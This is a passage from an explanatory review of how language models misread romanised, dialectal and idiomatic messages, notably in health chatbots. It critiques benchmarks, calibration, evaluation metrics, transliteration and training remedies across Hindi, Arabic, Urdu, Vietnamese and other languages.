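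Of the 111 models, 73 did significantly better on standard expressions, and only 10 did significantly better on Quebec ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 99.0% on standard expressions and 95.4% on Quebec ones, while GPT-5.1 scored 98.3% and 90.1%. GPT-4o mini scored 92.6% and 73.9%, so it got about one in 14 standard expressions wrong and about one in four Quebec ones.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of expressions. The standard set comes mainly from a book of the French public's 1,001 favourite expressions, while most of the Quebec set comes from general dictionaries, which may include rare or old-fashioned entries. Nobody tested how many of the Quebec expressions people in Quebec know, so it is unclear how much of the gap would affect an ordinary user.

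Beauchemin and colleagues also claim that over 40% of the models did worse than random guessing on Quebec idioms, and that training on standard French misleads them. Their own count is 40 of 111, or 36%, and many of these models scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. Some of the lowest scores probably reflect answers that the scoring program could not read. GPT-OSS 20B scored 53.1% on standard expressions but 6.7% on Quebec ones, which is lower than guessing should give. The results also list what seems to be the same Aya model twice, with 67.3% on standard expressions in one row and 0% in the other.

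Arabic tests give similar results but are harder to interpret. *Beyond Understanding* (2025) reports that models did about 10% worse on Egyptian Arabic idioms than on proverbs in Modern Standard Arabic. The idioms and proverbs differ in both dialect and kind of expression. A proverb is often a whole sentence with a general lesson, so its meaning may be easier to guess than that of a short idiom.

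Choosing an idiom's definition is also easier for a model than applying it. *Jawaher* (2025) found that models could translate proverbs from various Arabic dialects but had trouble explaining them. *Chengyu-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models could reliably tell whether a Chinese idiom was positive or negative but struggled to judge whether a writer had used it correctly. A model might likewise choose "pregnant" as the definition of *pet se hona* in a quiz but overlook the expression in a message about swollen feet.

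*Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 19 models translated Moroccan Arabic idioms, metaphors and proverbs into English with how well they chose between a literal and a figurative translation. Models that did well on one task did not always do well on the other. The figurative translation was always correct in the choice task, so a model with the figurative bias that Almheiri and colleagues found would score well without using the context.

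### Illness and distress

Reading an idiom literally can hide a health problem or suggest one that doesn't exist. One Moroccan expression in R'baiti and colleagues' collection means that someone has lost his mind, but its literal translation, "the bird flew away from him", removes the only sign of a mental health problem. Another, "there is dough in his belly", describes an evasive person, but a model that reads it literally may take it for a stomach complaint.

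Researchers also use the term *idiom of distress*, which *The Role of Partisan Culture in Mental Health Language Online* (2025) traces to medical anthropology. It covers any way of talking about mental health shaped by a person's culture, identity and surroundings, including plain statements. The paper cites earlier findings that users from India, Malaysia and the Philippines used fewer clinical terms on a support forum. A chatbot that looks for words such as "depression" could therefore miss their distress even if it interprets each sentence correctly.

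For *Lost without translation* (2025), Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues collected 247 phrases in 11 languages spoken in India, mostly from mental health professionals. Each phrase was a person's answer to a question about mood when they were depressed, in a normal mood, euphorically manic or irritably manic. Embedding models turned the phrases into vectors, and a program sorted the vectors into four groups without seeing the mood labels. The main score is about 0 for random groups and 1 for groups that match the four moods exactly.

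The phrases scored 0.002 in native script and 0.003 in Latin letters. In native script, 31% got the right label, about the same as if every phrase had been labelled "depressed". After Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the phrases into English, the score rose to 0.60 and the share of right labels to 80%. Translations by bilingual psychiatrists did only slightly better, at 0.62 and 81%.

Shivaprakash and colleagues conclude that current models cannot meaningfully represent moods expressed in Indian languages. Their results are evidence against such a broad claim, because Gemini translated the phrases so well that it must have understood most of them. The sorting program may have grouped the untranslated phrases by language instead of mood, which it could not do once they were all in English. Many of the phrases are also not idioms in the narrower sense. For example, *Bahot chidchidaahat ho rahi hai*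 is an ordinary Hindi way to say "I've been feeling very irritable". The study shows a problem for software that sorts messages by their vectors, but it did not test what advice a chatbot would give.

### Idioms in Latin letters

Nobody seems to have measured how much further accuracy falls when an idiom is also romanised. Shivaprakash and colleagues used both scripts, but scores in both were near zero, too low to show a difference. The closest evidence is that most models misread *bacha rukna* ("to conceive"), a phrase from the Mumbai health chatbot. There was no Devanagari version for comparison, so the romanised spelling may not have contributed to the mistake.

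A test would need four versions of each message. For the pregnant woman, these would be मैं पेट से हूँ and *mai pet se hu*, and the plain equivalents मैं गर्भवती हूँ and *mai garbhvati hu*. The extra loss from combining the two difficulties is the script gap for the idiom minus the script gap for the plain wording:

extra loss = (idiom in native script − idiom romanised) − (plain in native script − plain romanised)

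Romanised spelling could make idioms harder or easier for a model to recognise. Models may recognise an idiom partly by its fixed wording, and romanised spelling varies from writer to writer. But people use many idioms mainly in casual writing, so some may appear in a model's training data more often in Latin letters than in Devanagari.

The effect of code-switching on idioms is just as uncertain, and the usual way of creating mixed sentences would make it hard to test. A Hindi speaker might well write *meri wife pet se hai*, "my wife is pregnant", keeping the idiom. A program that replaces Hindi nouns with English ones could produce *meri wife stomach se hai*, which destroys the idiom. If a model then missed the pregnancy, the error would probably come from the test sentence rather than the model.

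## How a fluent answer can hide a lost meaning

A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, choosing each from the tokens likely to follow the user's message and the reply so far. No step compares the result with what the user meant. If the model has misread the message, its reply can be just as grammatical, polite and well organised as a good one, but it answers a different question. A simplified formula separates the two parts:

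P(reply | message) = Σ P(reading | message) × P(reply | reading)

The sum runs over the possible readings of the message. Romanised spelling, code-switching, dialect and idioms mainly affect the first factor, the model's choice of reading, while how well the reply is written depends mainly on the second. In the test by Jawad and colleagues, the model that turned a question about curd into one about the sea still wrote a good English sentence.

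### From one vowel to the wrong advice

Suppose a woman writes *BP ki dawai kam ni kr rhi. aage kya kru?* She means "My blood pressure medicine isn't working. What should I do next?" As *kam* can stand for काम ("work") or कम ("less"), the first sentence has a second reading, "I'm not reducing my blood pressure medicine." The grammar doesn't rule it out. Hindi speakers often omit "I", and *kr rhi* fits both a feminine noun like *dawai* ("medicine") and a woman talking about herself. This example is constructed, but each step could happen:

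1. The tokeniser produces the same tokens for *kam* whichever word she meant.
2. The model leans slightly towards "less", perhaps because its training text often mentions reducing a dose.
3. It begins the reply with "That's good, keep taking it."
4. The rest follows from that opening. The model tells her not to change the dose without asking her doctor, to take the tablet at the same time every day and to eat less salt.

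All of this is reasonable general advice, but it doesn't tell her to measure her blood pressure and contact her doctor soon if it is still high, which is what she needed to hear.

The woman sees a confident reply in her own language about the right medicine. The only clue to the mistake is the opening, "That's good", which is an odd response to a medicine that has failed, but she may take it for politeness. She can't see that the model rated another reading almost as likely. A partial misreading can be more dangerous than a total one, because a reply about a completely different subject would have alerted her.

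Showing her the model's average certainty would not help much either, because one nearly even choice barely changes the average. Suppose the reply has 40 tokens. The first, which commits the model to a reading, has a probability of 0.55, and the other 39 each have a probability of 0.90. The geometric mean is 0.89, compared with 0.90 if the first token had been as probable as the rest.

Older translation systems had a related problem. In *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (2022), people marked each word in 200 Chinese-English translations as right or wrong. The system had given high probabilities to 35.8% of the wrong words.

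### Perfect scores for copied English

Researchers who rely on automatic scores can also miss a failed reply. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma and colleagues took 142 English questions and answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Four models rewrote each pair in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, keeping some English words where this sounded natural. The researchers used an embedding model, BGE-M3, to measure the cosine similarity between each rewritten answer and its English original. Three native speakers, one per language, rated 72 of the 1,704 answers.

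Qwen3.5-35B sometimes returned the English answer word for word instead of translating it into romanised Telugu. These copies received a similarity of 1.00, the highest possible, because the score compares the output's vector with that of the English text, and identical texts have identical vectors. Its genuine romanised Telugu averaged only 0.67. Any real translation changes the tokens and so moves the vector at least a little, and probably further in romanised Telugu, which is likely to be rare in an embedding model's training data. A second automatic score, BERTScore, also rose with the share of English words Qwen kept, with a correlation of 0.96. For BGE-M3 the correlation was 0.81.

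Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely copied English, but it switched to native script in 24 of its 142 Telugu answers, 19 of its Kannada answers and 8 of its Hindi answers. It also put the Russian word for "only" into a Telugu answer about work and life, which had a similarity of 0.81 but a native-speaker rating of 3 out of 12. Qwen also repeated words over and over in 13 answers. The raters judged all 13 unusable, but the answers' similarities were between 0.38 and 0.72.

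Sharma and colleagues therefore gave a score of zero to copies, empty answers, endless repetition and any answer containing native script. The table shows the results under this rule. Its ratings cover the 72 selected answers, and its other columns cover all 426 answers per model.

| Model | Native-speaker rating (out of 12) | Average similarity | Answers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.73 | 0.790 | 2 |
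| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.30 | 0.786 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.91 | 0.686 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.48 | 0.641 | 40 |

Sharma and colleagues write that the automatic scores at least rank the models correctly, but for the top two this is true only because invalid answers score zero. Without those zeros, Claude's average similarity would be 0.803 and GPT-5.5's 0.794, the reverse of the native speakers' ranking. Sharma and colleagues also overestimate how much the zeros lower Gemini's Telugu score. They estimate that it would rise from 0.63 to about 0.82 without the invalid answers, level with GPT-5.5, but their own figures give 0.76.

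A language model was no better as a judge. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of the selected answers differed from the native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12 on average. It gave one Gemini answer 10.4 points, while the native reader gave it 3. Claude was also one of the four models being tested, which makes it a questionable choice of judge.

### What the ratings measure

Sharma and colleagues claim that automatic scores underestimate the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude by a factor of 357. They calculate this by dividing the gap in ratings, 1.43 points, by the gap in cosine similarity, 0.004. But the ratings run from 0 to 12, while the similarities here run from about 0 to 1. Dividing the rating gap by 12 to put it on a similar scale gives 0.119, which is about 30 times 0.004.

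Even a ratio of 30 means little. Similarity scores use only part of their scale, since endlessly repetitive text can still score 0.72. The ratio is also unstable because the similarity gap is close to zero. If that gap had been 0.001 instead of 0.004, the ratio would have been 119. The two gaps also come from different samples. Native speakers rated an average of about 18 answers per model, and the researchers had picked many of these because something seemed wrong with them.

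Kannada answers received slightly higher ratings than Telugu ones (7.11 against 6.89), although their similarity scores were mostly lower. Sharma and colleagues suggest that models write Kannada well when they succeed at all. But each language had only one rater, so we can't tell whether the Kannada answers were better or their rater was less strict.

The rating also leaves out whether the meaning survived, which matters most here. Its 12 points cover naturalness, grammar, word choice, register (how formal the language is) and usability. The raters' form had a separate item for this, but the published totals don't include it. GPT-5.5's lead over Claude therefore mainly reflects writing quality, and a natural-sounding answer that had lost a "not" could still have scored well.

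The models also received the correct English answer, so they did not have to understand a romanised question or recall a fact. The study is good evidence that similarity scores can miss obvious failures, but it does not show that people who write in Latin letters get factually wrong answers.

### Good grammar and impossible events

*Multilingual in Name Only?* (Adeeba, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines meaning more directly, using Urdu stories. GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 each wrote 31 stories set in Pakistan, in Urdu script. A native speaker marked the errors in all 93, and four others independently marked 60 of them. Their agreement was high, at 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

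The annotators found 50 *context mismatches*, sentences that are well formed but contradict the story or common knowledge. GPT-5.1 produced 8 of them and the other two models 21 each. In one story, a paragraph says a daughter was lost five years earlier and also that she is still being educated. In another, a mother sews a blanket for her son after he has left. Other sentences describe a chandelier in a bus and books in a thermos flask.

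Many of the mismatches involve words for relatives. Urdu has different words for a father's mother (*dadi*) and a mother's mother (*nani*), and DeepSeek used *dadi* for a maternal grandmother. English has one word for both, so Adeeba and colleagues suspect that the models work from English concepts. But at least one of the errors they list is, as they describe it, correct usage. A man writing to his sister calls her son *bhanja*, which means "sister's son".

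The annotators also marked 316 grammar errors in the stories, about six for every context mismatch. The study lists 172 grammatical but meaningless sentences as well, though this figure is unreliable because the counts for each model are identical to those for agreement errors. One row of the table is probably a copy of the other.

Adeeba and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 proofread 15 of the stories. It matched the human annotators on about 90% of the errors in grammar, agreement, spelling and spacing, but missed contextual errors such as the cremation of a Muslim character and a woman who is given masculine verbs later in her story. The researchers conclude that proofreading by a model cannot repair such errors. However, they had prompted the model to look for five kinds of error, none of which was a contradiction, and not to rewrite whole sentences. It might have found more contradictions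 if they had prompted it to look for them. Even so, polishing text this way removes the small errors that might have made a reader suspicious and leaves the contradictions in place.

These models lost the meaning while writing in standard script, not by misreading a romanised question. The models also wrote 21 stories in English, but the study compared other features, such as how friendly the characters are, so it is unclear how many context mismatches are specific to Urdu.

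### Does the model sound less sure?

A misreading would do less harm if the model expressed doubt whenever its accuracy fell. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

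where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and n the total. Confidence may be a number the model states when asked, or a probability that researchers read from inside the model. It can be far too high even in standard English. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model gave its answers to English medical questions an average probability of 95%, and 56% of them were right.

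Romanised spelling makes a model more overconfident if it lowers accuracy but barely changes confidence. Suppose a model is 85% confident and 80% accurate in Devanagari, but 83% confident and 65% accurate on the same questions in Latin letters. It would sound almost as sure as before, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would have grown from 5 points to 18. These numbers are invented because there seem to be no published tests of stated confidence on romanised questions.

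In a medical triage study, Khullar and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B at five temperatures and found that it changed its label more often for romanised messages than for native-script ones. Models also chose "insufficient information" more often for romanised messages. They do seem to become less certain, but a patient would learn little from this. She sees only one reply, so she can't notice that the label changes. When models mislabelled romanised messages, their explanations also often described the message as the problem, with phrases like "message vague" and "lacks details". When they mislabelled native-script messages, their explanations more often used medical terms such as "chest indrawing".

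Tests of other languages in standard writing suggest that a model's confidence is only loosely related to its accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong in English, compared with 18% when the same questions were asked in Mandarin. On *MSQA* (2026), a test of facts about different cultures, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported over 90% confidence.

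A model can be less confident in the language where it is more accurate. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), a Llama model judged how difficult texts from a children's encyclopedia were to read. It was right 94.7% of the time in French and 88.7% in English, but its average confidence was 7.6 in French and 8.0 in English, on a scale of 1 to 9. Its confidence may have depended on the language rather than on its accuracy.

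A model's confidence is sometimes a good guide to whether it is right. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) found that models were right over 90% of the time on Brazilian university entrance questions when they reported little uncertainty, and less often as their uncertainty rose. These questions are in formal Portuguese. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a list of labels and gives each a probability. Jev's calibration error was only 0.063 when it identified features of Indian English, the lowest of 22 models. But spotting a dialect feature is not the same as understanding what the writer wants. When Jev had to label empathy in support conversations, it was often highly confident and hardly better than chance.

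Even if a model's confidence were well calibrated, it might not separate right answers from wrong ones. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a confidence score that depends only on how hard the question is. Its calibration error was almost zero, yet it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same score. They then tested ten real methods on 11 models. Most gave steady scores when only the wording changed, but did not reliably distinguish answers with different meanings. For the woman with high blood pressure, such a method might give "keep taking it" and "call your doctor" the same score. A confident tone is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the message, though an expression of doubt is still worth taking seriously.

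### Checks that expose a lost meaning

The simplest check is to have the chatbot restate the question in different words or another script before it answers. Repeating *dawai kam ni kr rhi* leaves the ambiguity in place, but in Devanagari the model has to write either काम or कम, and in English either "isn't working" or "not reducing". The woman can then correct a misreading. Asking "Did you understand me?" is much less useful, because a model that has misread the message will probably answer yes. Restating only tests comprehension, though, and models in the triage study sometimes described a message correctly and then gave it the wrong label.

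A second check is to ask the same question in another form and compare the answers. The woman could write in Devanagari, or replace the ambiguous word and type *asar ni kr rhi* ("is having no effect"). She should start a new conversation so that the first reply doesn't influence the second. If the advice changes, at least one reply is probably based on a misreading. If it stays the same, the model may still have misread both versions. This can happen with an idiom like *bacha rukna* ("to conceive"), which is no clearer in Devanagari.

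Researchers who compare answers this way also need repeat runs of the same message as a control. They should not use embedding similarity for the comparison, because it can miss important differences between answers with similar wording, such as "keep taking it" and "keep taking it, but call your doctor today".

Negations, quantities and names need their own check because they are short and easy to lose. In *Asha ne do goli li, Usha ne ni li* ("Asha took two tablets, Usha didn't take any"), a model could read *do* as the English verb, overlook *ni* ("not") or confuse the two names. A general summary such as "you are asking about two people and their tablets" would hide all three mistakes. Asking who took tablets and how many is a better test. A developer can build many such sentences, change one detail at a time, and count how often the answer changes to match.

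These checks do not replace review by people who speak the language. Reviewers need to see the user's message as well as the reply, because the reply to the blood pressure question looks fine by itself. They should write down what the user is asking before they read the reply, so that a fluent answer does not influence how they interpret the message. They should also rate meaning separately from style, and at least two reviewers should rate some of the same replies.

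The number of replies reviewed also matters. If 2% of a chatbot's replies rest on a misreading, a reviewer who reads 30 at random has only a 45% chance of seeing at least one, and needs to read about 150 for a 95% chance. Reviewing a sample chosen for likely problems, like the 24 answers per language in *The Invisible Gap*, reveals kinds of failure faster but cannot show how common they are.

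## What narrows the gap: conversion, clarification and training

Developers can reduce these errors by rewriting a message before the model answers it, by having the chatbot check its reading with a person, or by training the model on more of the writing people use. Rewriting has the best evidence, because Khullar and colleagues tested it on messages from real patients. Training has produced larger gains, but they were measured on questions that a program had romanised.

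### How converters choose a word

A *rule-based* converter replaces Latin letters with native ones using a fixed table. It needs little computing power and is predictable, but it converts a given spelling the same way in every context. A *trained* converter learns from pairs of romanised and native-script text, so it can learn that *krna* and *karna* are both करना ("to do") without a separate rule for each. If it was trained only on single words, it can't use the rest of the sentence. A *language model* can convert a whole message when prompted. It takes context into account, but it needs more computing power and may change the wording as well as the script.

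The invented sentence *dawai se dard kam hua par kam pe nahi ja pa rahi* means "the medicine reduced the pain but I can't go to work". The first *kam* is कम ("less") and the second is काम ("work"). A converter that handles each word separately will convert both to the same word and get one wrong. One that uses context can combine how well each word fits the sentence with how often people spell that word *kam*. The table uses the invented spelling rates from the earlier example (95% for कम and 40% for काम) and invented figures for how well each word fits.

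| Position of *kam* | Fit of कम | Fit of काम | Fit × spelling rate, कम | Fit × spelling rate, काम | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After *dard* ("pain") | 98% | 2% | 0.931 | 0.008 | कम, 99% likely |
| Before *pe* ("to") | 3% | 97% | 0.029 | 0.388 | काम, 93% likely |

Context can't always settle which word the writer meant. In *dawai kam kar rahi hai*, both readings of *kam* may fit, but the converter has to write one of them. The answering model then receives Devanagari with no sign that another reading existed. A developer could avoid this by giving the model the original message as well.

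Language models also differ greatly in how well they convert text between scripts. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, compares models on converting Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic between Arabic script and Latin letters. A language model graded the conversions from 0 to 5, and the table shows the averages multiplied by 20.

| Model | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|
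| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.6 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.3 | 96.7 |
| Jais 3 32B | 90.1 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.5 | 93.8 |
| Jais 3 7B | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Jais 3 0.9B | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 64.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 49.0 | 83.5 |

Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B are similar in size, but Gemma scores 27 points higher on Egyptian Arabic. A developer therefore needs to test a converter on the variety their users write. These scores cover conversion both into and out of Arabic script, but only conversion into it would help a model read a romanised message.

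### Why conversion helped in triage but not in Bangla

Jawad and colleagues used rules to turn romanised Bangla back into Bangla script, but two models translated the converted text no better than the romanised text. When Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert romanised patient messages, its triage score recovered 4.8 of the 6 points it had lost. Several differences between the studies could explain the contrasting results.

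The converter is the most likely explanation. The Bangla rules produced so many errors that the models received garbled text, while GPT-4o could use context to choose between possible words.

The tasks also differed in how much a wrong word matters. A translation score falls with almost every misread word, while a triage label may depend on a single word such as "bleeding". A poor converter could therefore leave most triage labels unchanged if it got those key words right.

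Spelling may also account for some of the gain in triage. GPT-4o had to write out the women's shortened words in full, whereas the Bangla text already followed the regular conventions of the Avro typing program.

Finally, the triage result pools six languages and includes many messages in Hindi, which models read well in Latin letters. Jawad and colleagues used regional dialects of Bangla, whose spelling is less standardised than Hindi's even in native script, so GPT-4o might convert them less accurately.

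An experiment could separate these explanations by collecting messages that people had typed in Hindi and in a Bangla dialect, and preparing five versions of each:

- the original message;
- the same words in Latin letters with full, regular spelling;
- a rule-based conversion to native script;
- a conversion by GPT-4o;
- a conversion by a native speaker, to show how much a nearly perfect converter could gain.

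One model would then translate and triage every version. If GPT-4o's conversions helped in both languages and both tasks while the rules did not, the converter would be the main explanation. If the rules helped with triage but not translation, their benefit would depend on the task. If full spelling in Latin letters worked as well as native script, developers would not need to change the script. About 1,000 messages per language should be enough, because the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points if conversion changed whether a tenth of the answers were right.

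### What conversion can erase

Someone who types *BAHUT khoon aa rha h* ("there is A LOT of blood") uses capitals for emphasis. Devanagari has no capitals, so an ordinary conversion loses them. A converter may also shorten a stretched word such as *bahuuut* to its normal form. Nobody seems to have tested whether models use these signs to judge urgency, but GPT-4o recognised fewer emergencies when Khullar and colleagues normalised every message. Their two-pass method limits this risk.

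Conversion can also hide where a writer comes from, because it turns spellings such as the Moroccan *r9i9* and the Lebanese *r2i2* into the same Arabic word. If another word in the message means different things in Morocco and Lebanon, the answering model has one less clue to the intended meaning.

Converting a dialect into the standard language changes the words themselves. Tran and colleagues describe ViDia2Std, a collection of over 13,000 pairs of dialect and standard Vietnamese sentences from all 63 provinces Vietnam had at the time. They found that conversion improved machine translation and sentiment analysis. Converters trained on an earlier collection, which paired central with northern Vietnamese, improved translation and text-image matching without any retraining of the main systems. None of these results measures whether converting dialect helps a chatbot answer more factual questions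 correctly.

A Vietnamese converter also has to use context. It should change *răng* to the standard *sao* when it means "why", but leave it alone in *Răng tôi đau* ("My tooth hurts"). Conversion mistakes matter more when the answering model already understands the dialect. GPT-4o lost only about 1 point on average in the dialect test by Tran and colleagues, so a converter that changed the meaning of even 2% of the questions could lower the model's accuracy overall.

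### Asking the user

When the context allows two readings, the writer is the best person to choose between them. For the constructed message about blood pressure medicine, the chatbot could ask *dawai asar nahi kar rahi, ya aap dawai ghata nahi rahi?* ("Is the medicine having no effect, or are you not reducing it?"). This wording avoids *kam*, so the woman can answer even if she does not read Devanagari easily.

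The Jais team built training data to teach the model when to ask about an ambiguous misspelling. Gemma 4 31B generated 10,000 prompts, half in English and half in Arabic, with misspellings that had more than one plausible correction. In one, a user asks about the growth of start-ups in "Duba", which could be a misspelling of Dubai or the Saudi town of Duba. The instructions were to answer using the likeliest reading when that was safe and to ask when a guess could mislead. The team left this data out of the final training because the model no longer showed the weakness it was meant to fix, so *Jais 3* does not measure how much the data would have helped.

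The team trained the model on 5,131 questions with recoverable errors, for which it should answer what the user meant. An earlier Jais model was asked in Arabic about the physical benefits of fasting, but one wrong letter had turned "fasting" into "the hunter", and the model described the benefits of hunting. Asking for confirmation here would waste the user's time, because the intended question is obvious.

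There seem to be no published measurements of how much time such questions take for people who write in Latin letters, or of how many people abandon the conversation. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot misreads 5 of 100 messages, and 10% of people leave when it asks them to confirm its reading. If it asks everyone, 10 people leave and it corrects at most 4.5 misreadings on average. If it asks only about the 20 messages it is least sure of, and these include 4 of the 5 misreadings, 2 people leave and it corrects up to 3.6 on average. Asking selectively is much better here, but only because the chatbot can tell which messages it has probably misread. Models often can't, as the tests of confidence in the previous section showed.

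Asking for confirmation also should not delay urgent advice. If one plausible reading of a message is an emergency, the chatbot can tell the user to seek help immediately and ask its clarifying question in the same reply.

### Sending doubtful messages to staff

A nurse who speaks the user's language can catch a misreading without asking the user anything, but a service has to decide which messages the nurse sees. One option is to compare the outputs of the five best triage models and send the nurse any message on which no more than three agree. Assuming two minutes per message, the review would take about nine hours for every 1,000 romanised messages the service receives and six and a half hours for every 1,000 in native script. The service would also have to run all five models, and the nurse would still not see messages that all five misread in the same way.

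Another option is to use a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know, so that a service could pass those questions to staff. On short factual questions in Arabic, the Jais 3 models declined in more than 68% of the cases where they failed to give the right answer. For most of the other open models in *Jais 3*, the figure was below 19%. The Jais 3 models reached this rate only when they were set to reason at length, and they had lower overall scores than the strongest models of their size, which attempted more questions. The test also used Arabic script, and a model that misreads a romanised question may answer the misread version instead of declining.

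### Making romanised training text

Training can remove the need for a separate conversion step, but developers first need enough romanised text. In October 2026, NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat released 225 billion tokens of it in 12 languages, alongside 2.6 trillion tokens in native script. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* describes how they made it:

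1. Gemma 4 31B translates a whole English document into an Indian language in native script.
2. The same model compares the translation with the English and gives it a score out of 100. If the score is below 75, the model rewrites the translation and scores it again. Translations that still fail are left out.
3. The model converts some of the accepted translations, about a tenth by volume, into Latin letters. It checks each result against the native-script version and rewrites it if necessary.

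The team had also tried generating romanised text directly from English. People who compared the results found that the direct method invented more content and left more words in English, so the team chose to translate first. Mistakes are also easier to find this way, because the last check compares two versions of the same Hindi or Tamil sentence.

Using one model as translator, converter and judge is a weakness, since it may miss its own mistakes. When the team deliberately inserted errors, the judge was worst at detecting omissions and leftover English. Leftover English was also one of the faults of the direct method, so some may remain in the released text.

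In the Malayalam tests described earlier, the model trained with romanised text beat the best model trained without it by 17.4 points on romanised exam questions and 43.0 points on word problems. These are the largest gains from any remedy here, but the models' training data differed in more than script, and the gain could be smaller on messages people type.

Training on some romanised text seems to do little harm to native-script performance. In a separate test across 12 languages, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat replaced a fifth of the synthetic native-script text with romanised text, and no average score on native-script questions changed by more than 0.6 points. But they do not report romanised scores for that model, or native-script scores for the Malayalam model with the large gains, so it is unclear whether one mixture can produce large romanised gains and keep native-script scores stable.

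### Romanised Arabic in Jais 3

The Jais team turned English web text into romanised Arabic in four dialect groups, apparently without producing an Arabic-script version first. The Indian project rejected this kind of direct generation. The generated text and romanised text from a collection of dialect conversations together made up about 16% of the 201.5 billion tokens in the main stage of additional training. The team later added about 170,000 examples of conversion between Arabic script and Latin letters.

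The usual quality filter for Arabic would have rejected the entire main collection of romanised text, because it looks for Arabic letters and common Arabic words. With those rules turned off, the team removed only 4.6% of it. Other developers who apply such filters may be deleting romanised Arabic from their training data without noticing. The team also removed 14,738 generated romanised answers that had Arabic letters inside words from a later training set.

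The smallest Jais 3 model scored 75.6 for Egyptian conversion, while the best other model of similar size scored 38.4. The advantage disappears among larger models, where Gemma 4 31B scores slightly higher than Jais 3 32B. The extra romanised text may therefore help small models most. To measure its effect, the team would have to train a version without that text, or at least publish the scores of the models it started from. The Arabic tests in *Jais 3* include no factual questions in Latin letters, so they do not show whether better conversion leads to more correct answers.

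The evidence for two methods described earlier is weaker. CANVAS, the correction for mixed-language questions, raised scores by less than a point on average, and the scores for training on romanised Bangla dialects are too irregular to use as evidence.

### Training on dialects

*DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of three stages of training on English dialects. In the first, *continued pretraining*, three small open models learned to predict about 20 million tokens of English from 18 countries and regions. The second, *supervised tuning*, used example questions with good answers. The third, *alignment*, rewarded the models for preferred replies, which in this study contained dialect features.

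The table shows scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks in standard English, and on VALUE, which puts the same tasks into African American English. The last column gives the range for three alignment methods.

| Model and test | Original model | After pretraining | After tuning | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, standard | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 63.6 to 64.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, dialect | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 64.8 to 66.2 |
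| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 48.9 to 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dialect | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 42.8 to 44.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, standard | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0 to 52.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, dialect | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 43.4 to 45.5 |

Painter and colleagues conclude that pretraining and tuning determine the scores, while alignment mainly changes how the models write. The table is consistent with this, but pretraining lowered every score, and tuning did not always make up the loss. After tuning, Qwen scored 9.5 points higher on dialect than it had originally, Llama scored about the same and Gemma scored 9 points lower. All three ended lower on standard English. The comparison has no model that received the same tuning but not the dialect text, so Qwen's gain may have little to do with dialect.

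Alignment sometimes changed scores a lot. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks in standard English, one method raised Qwen's score from 53.7 to 74.2 and another lowered Llama's from 45.6 to 30.7. Training a model for a single variety, such as Indian English, usually had small effects. None of the tests used messages people had sent to a chatbot, and the dialect tests did not measure factual accuracy.

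The changes in style were easier to see. In blind comparisons, judges who knew the variety found the Llama model tuned for it more dialectal than the ordinary one 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, excluding ties. For Australian English the figure was 48%, so they noticed no clear difference. Each variety had only two judges, who often disagreed. The model trained with one alignment method scored highest on the automatic measure of dialect features it was trained to raise, but the judges chose its replies least often as the most dialectal. Using a recognisable feature of Indian English, as in "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating", does not show that the model understood an Indian user's question any better.
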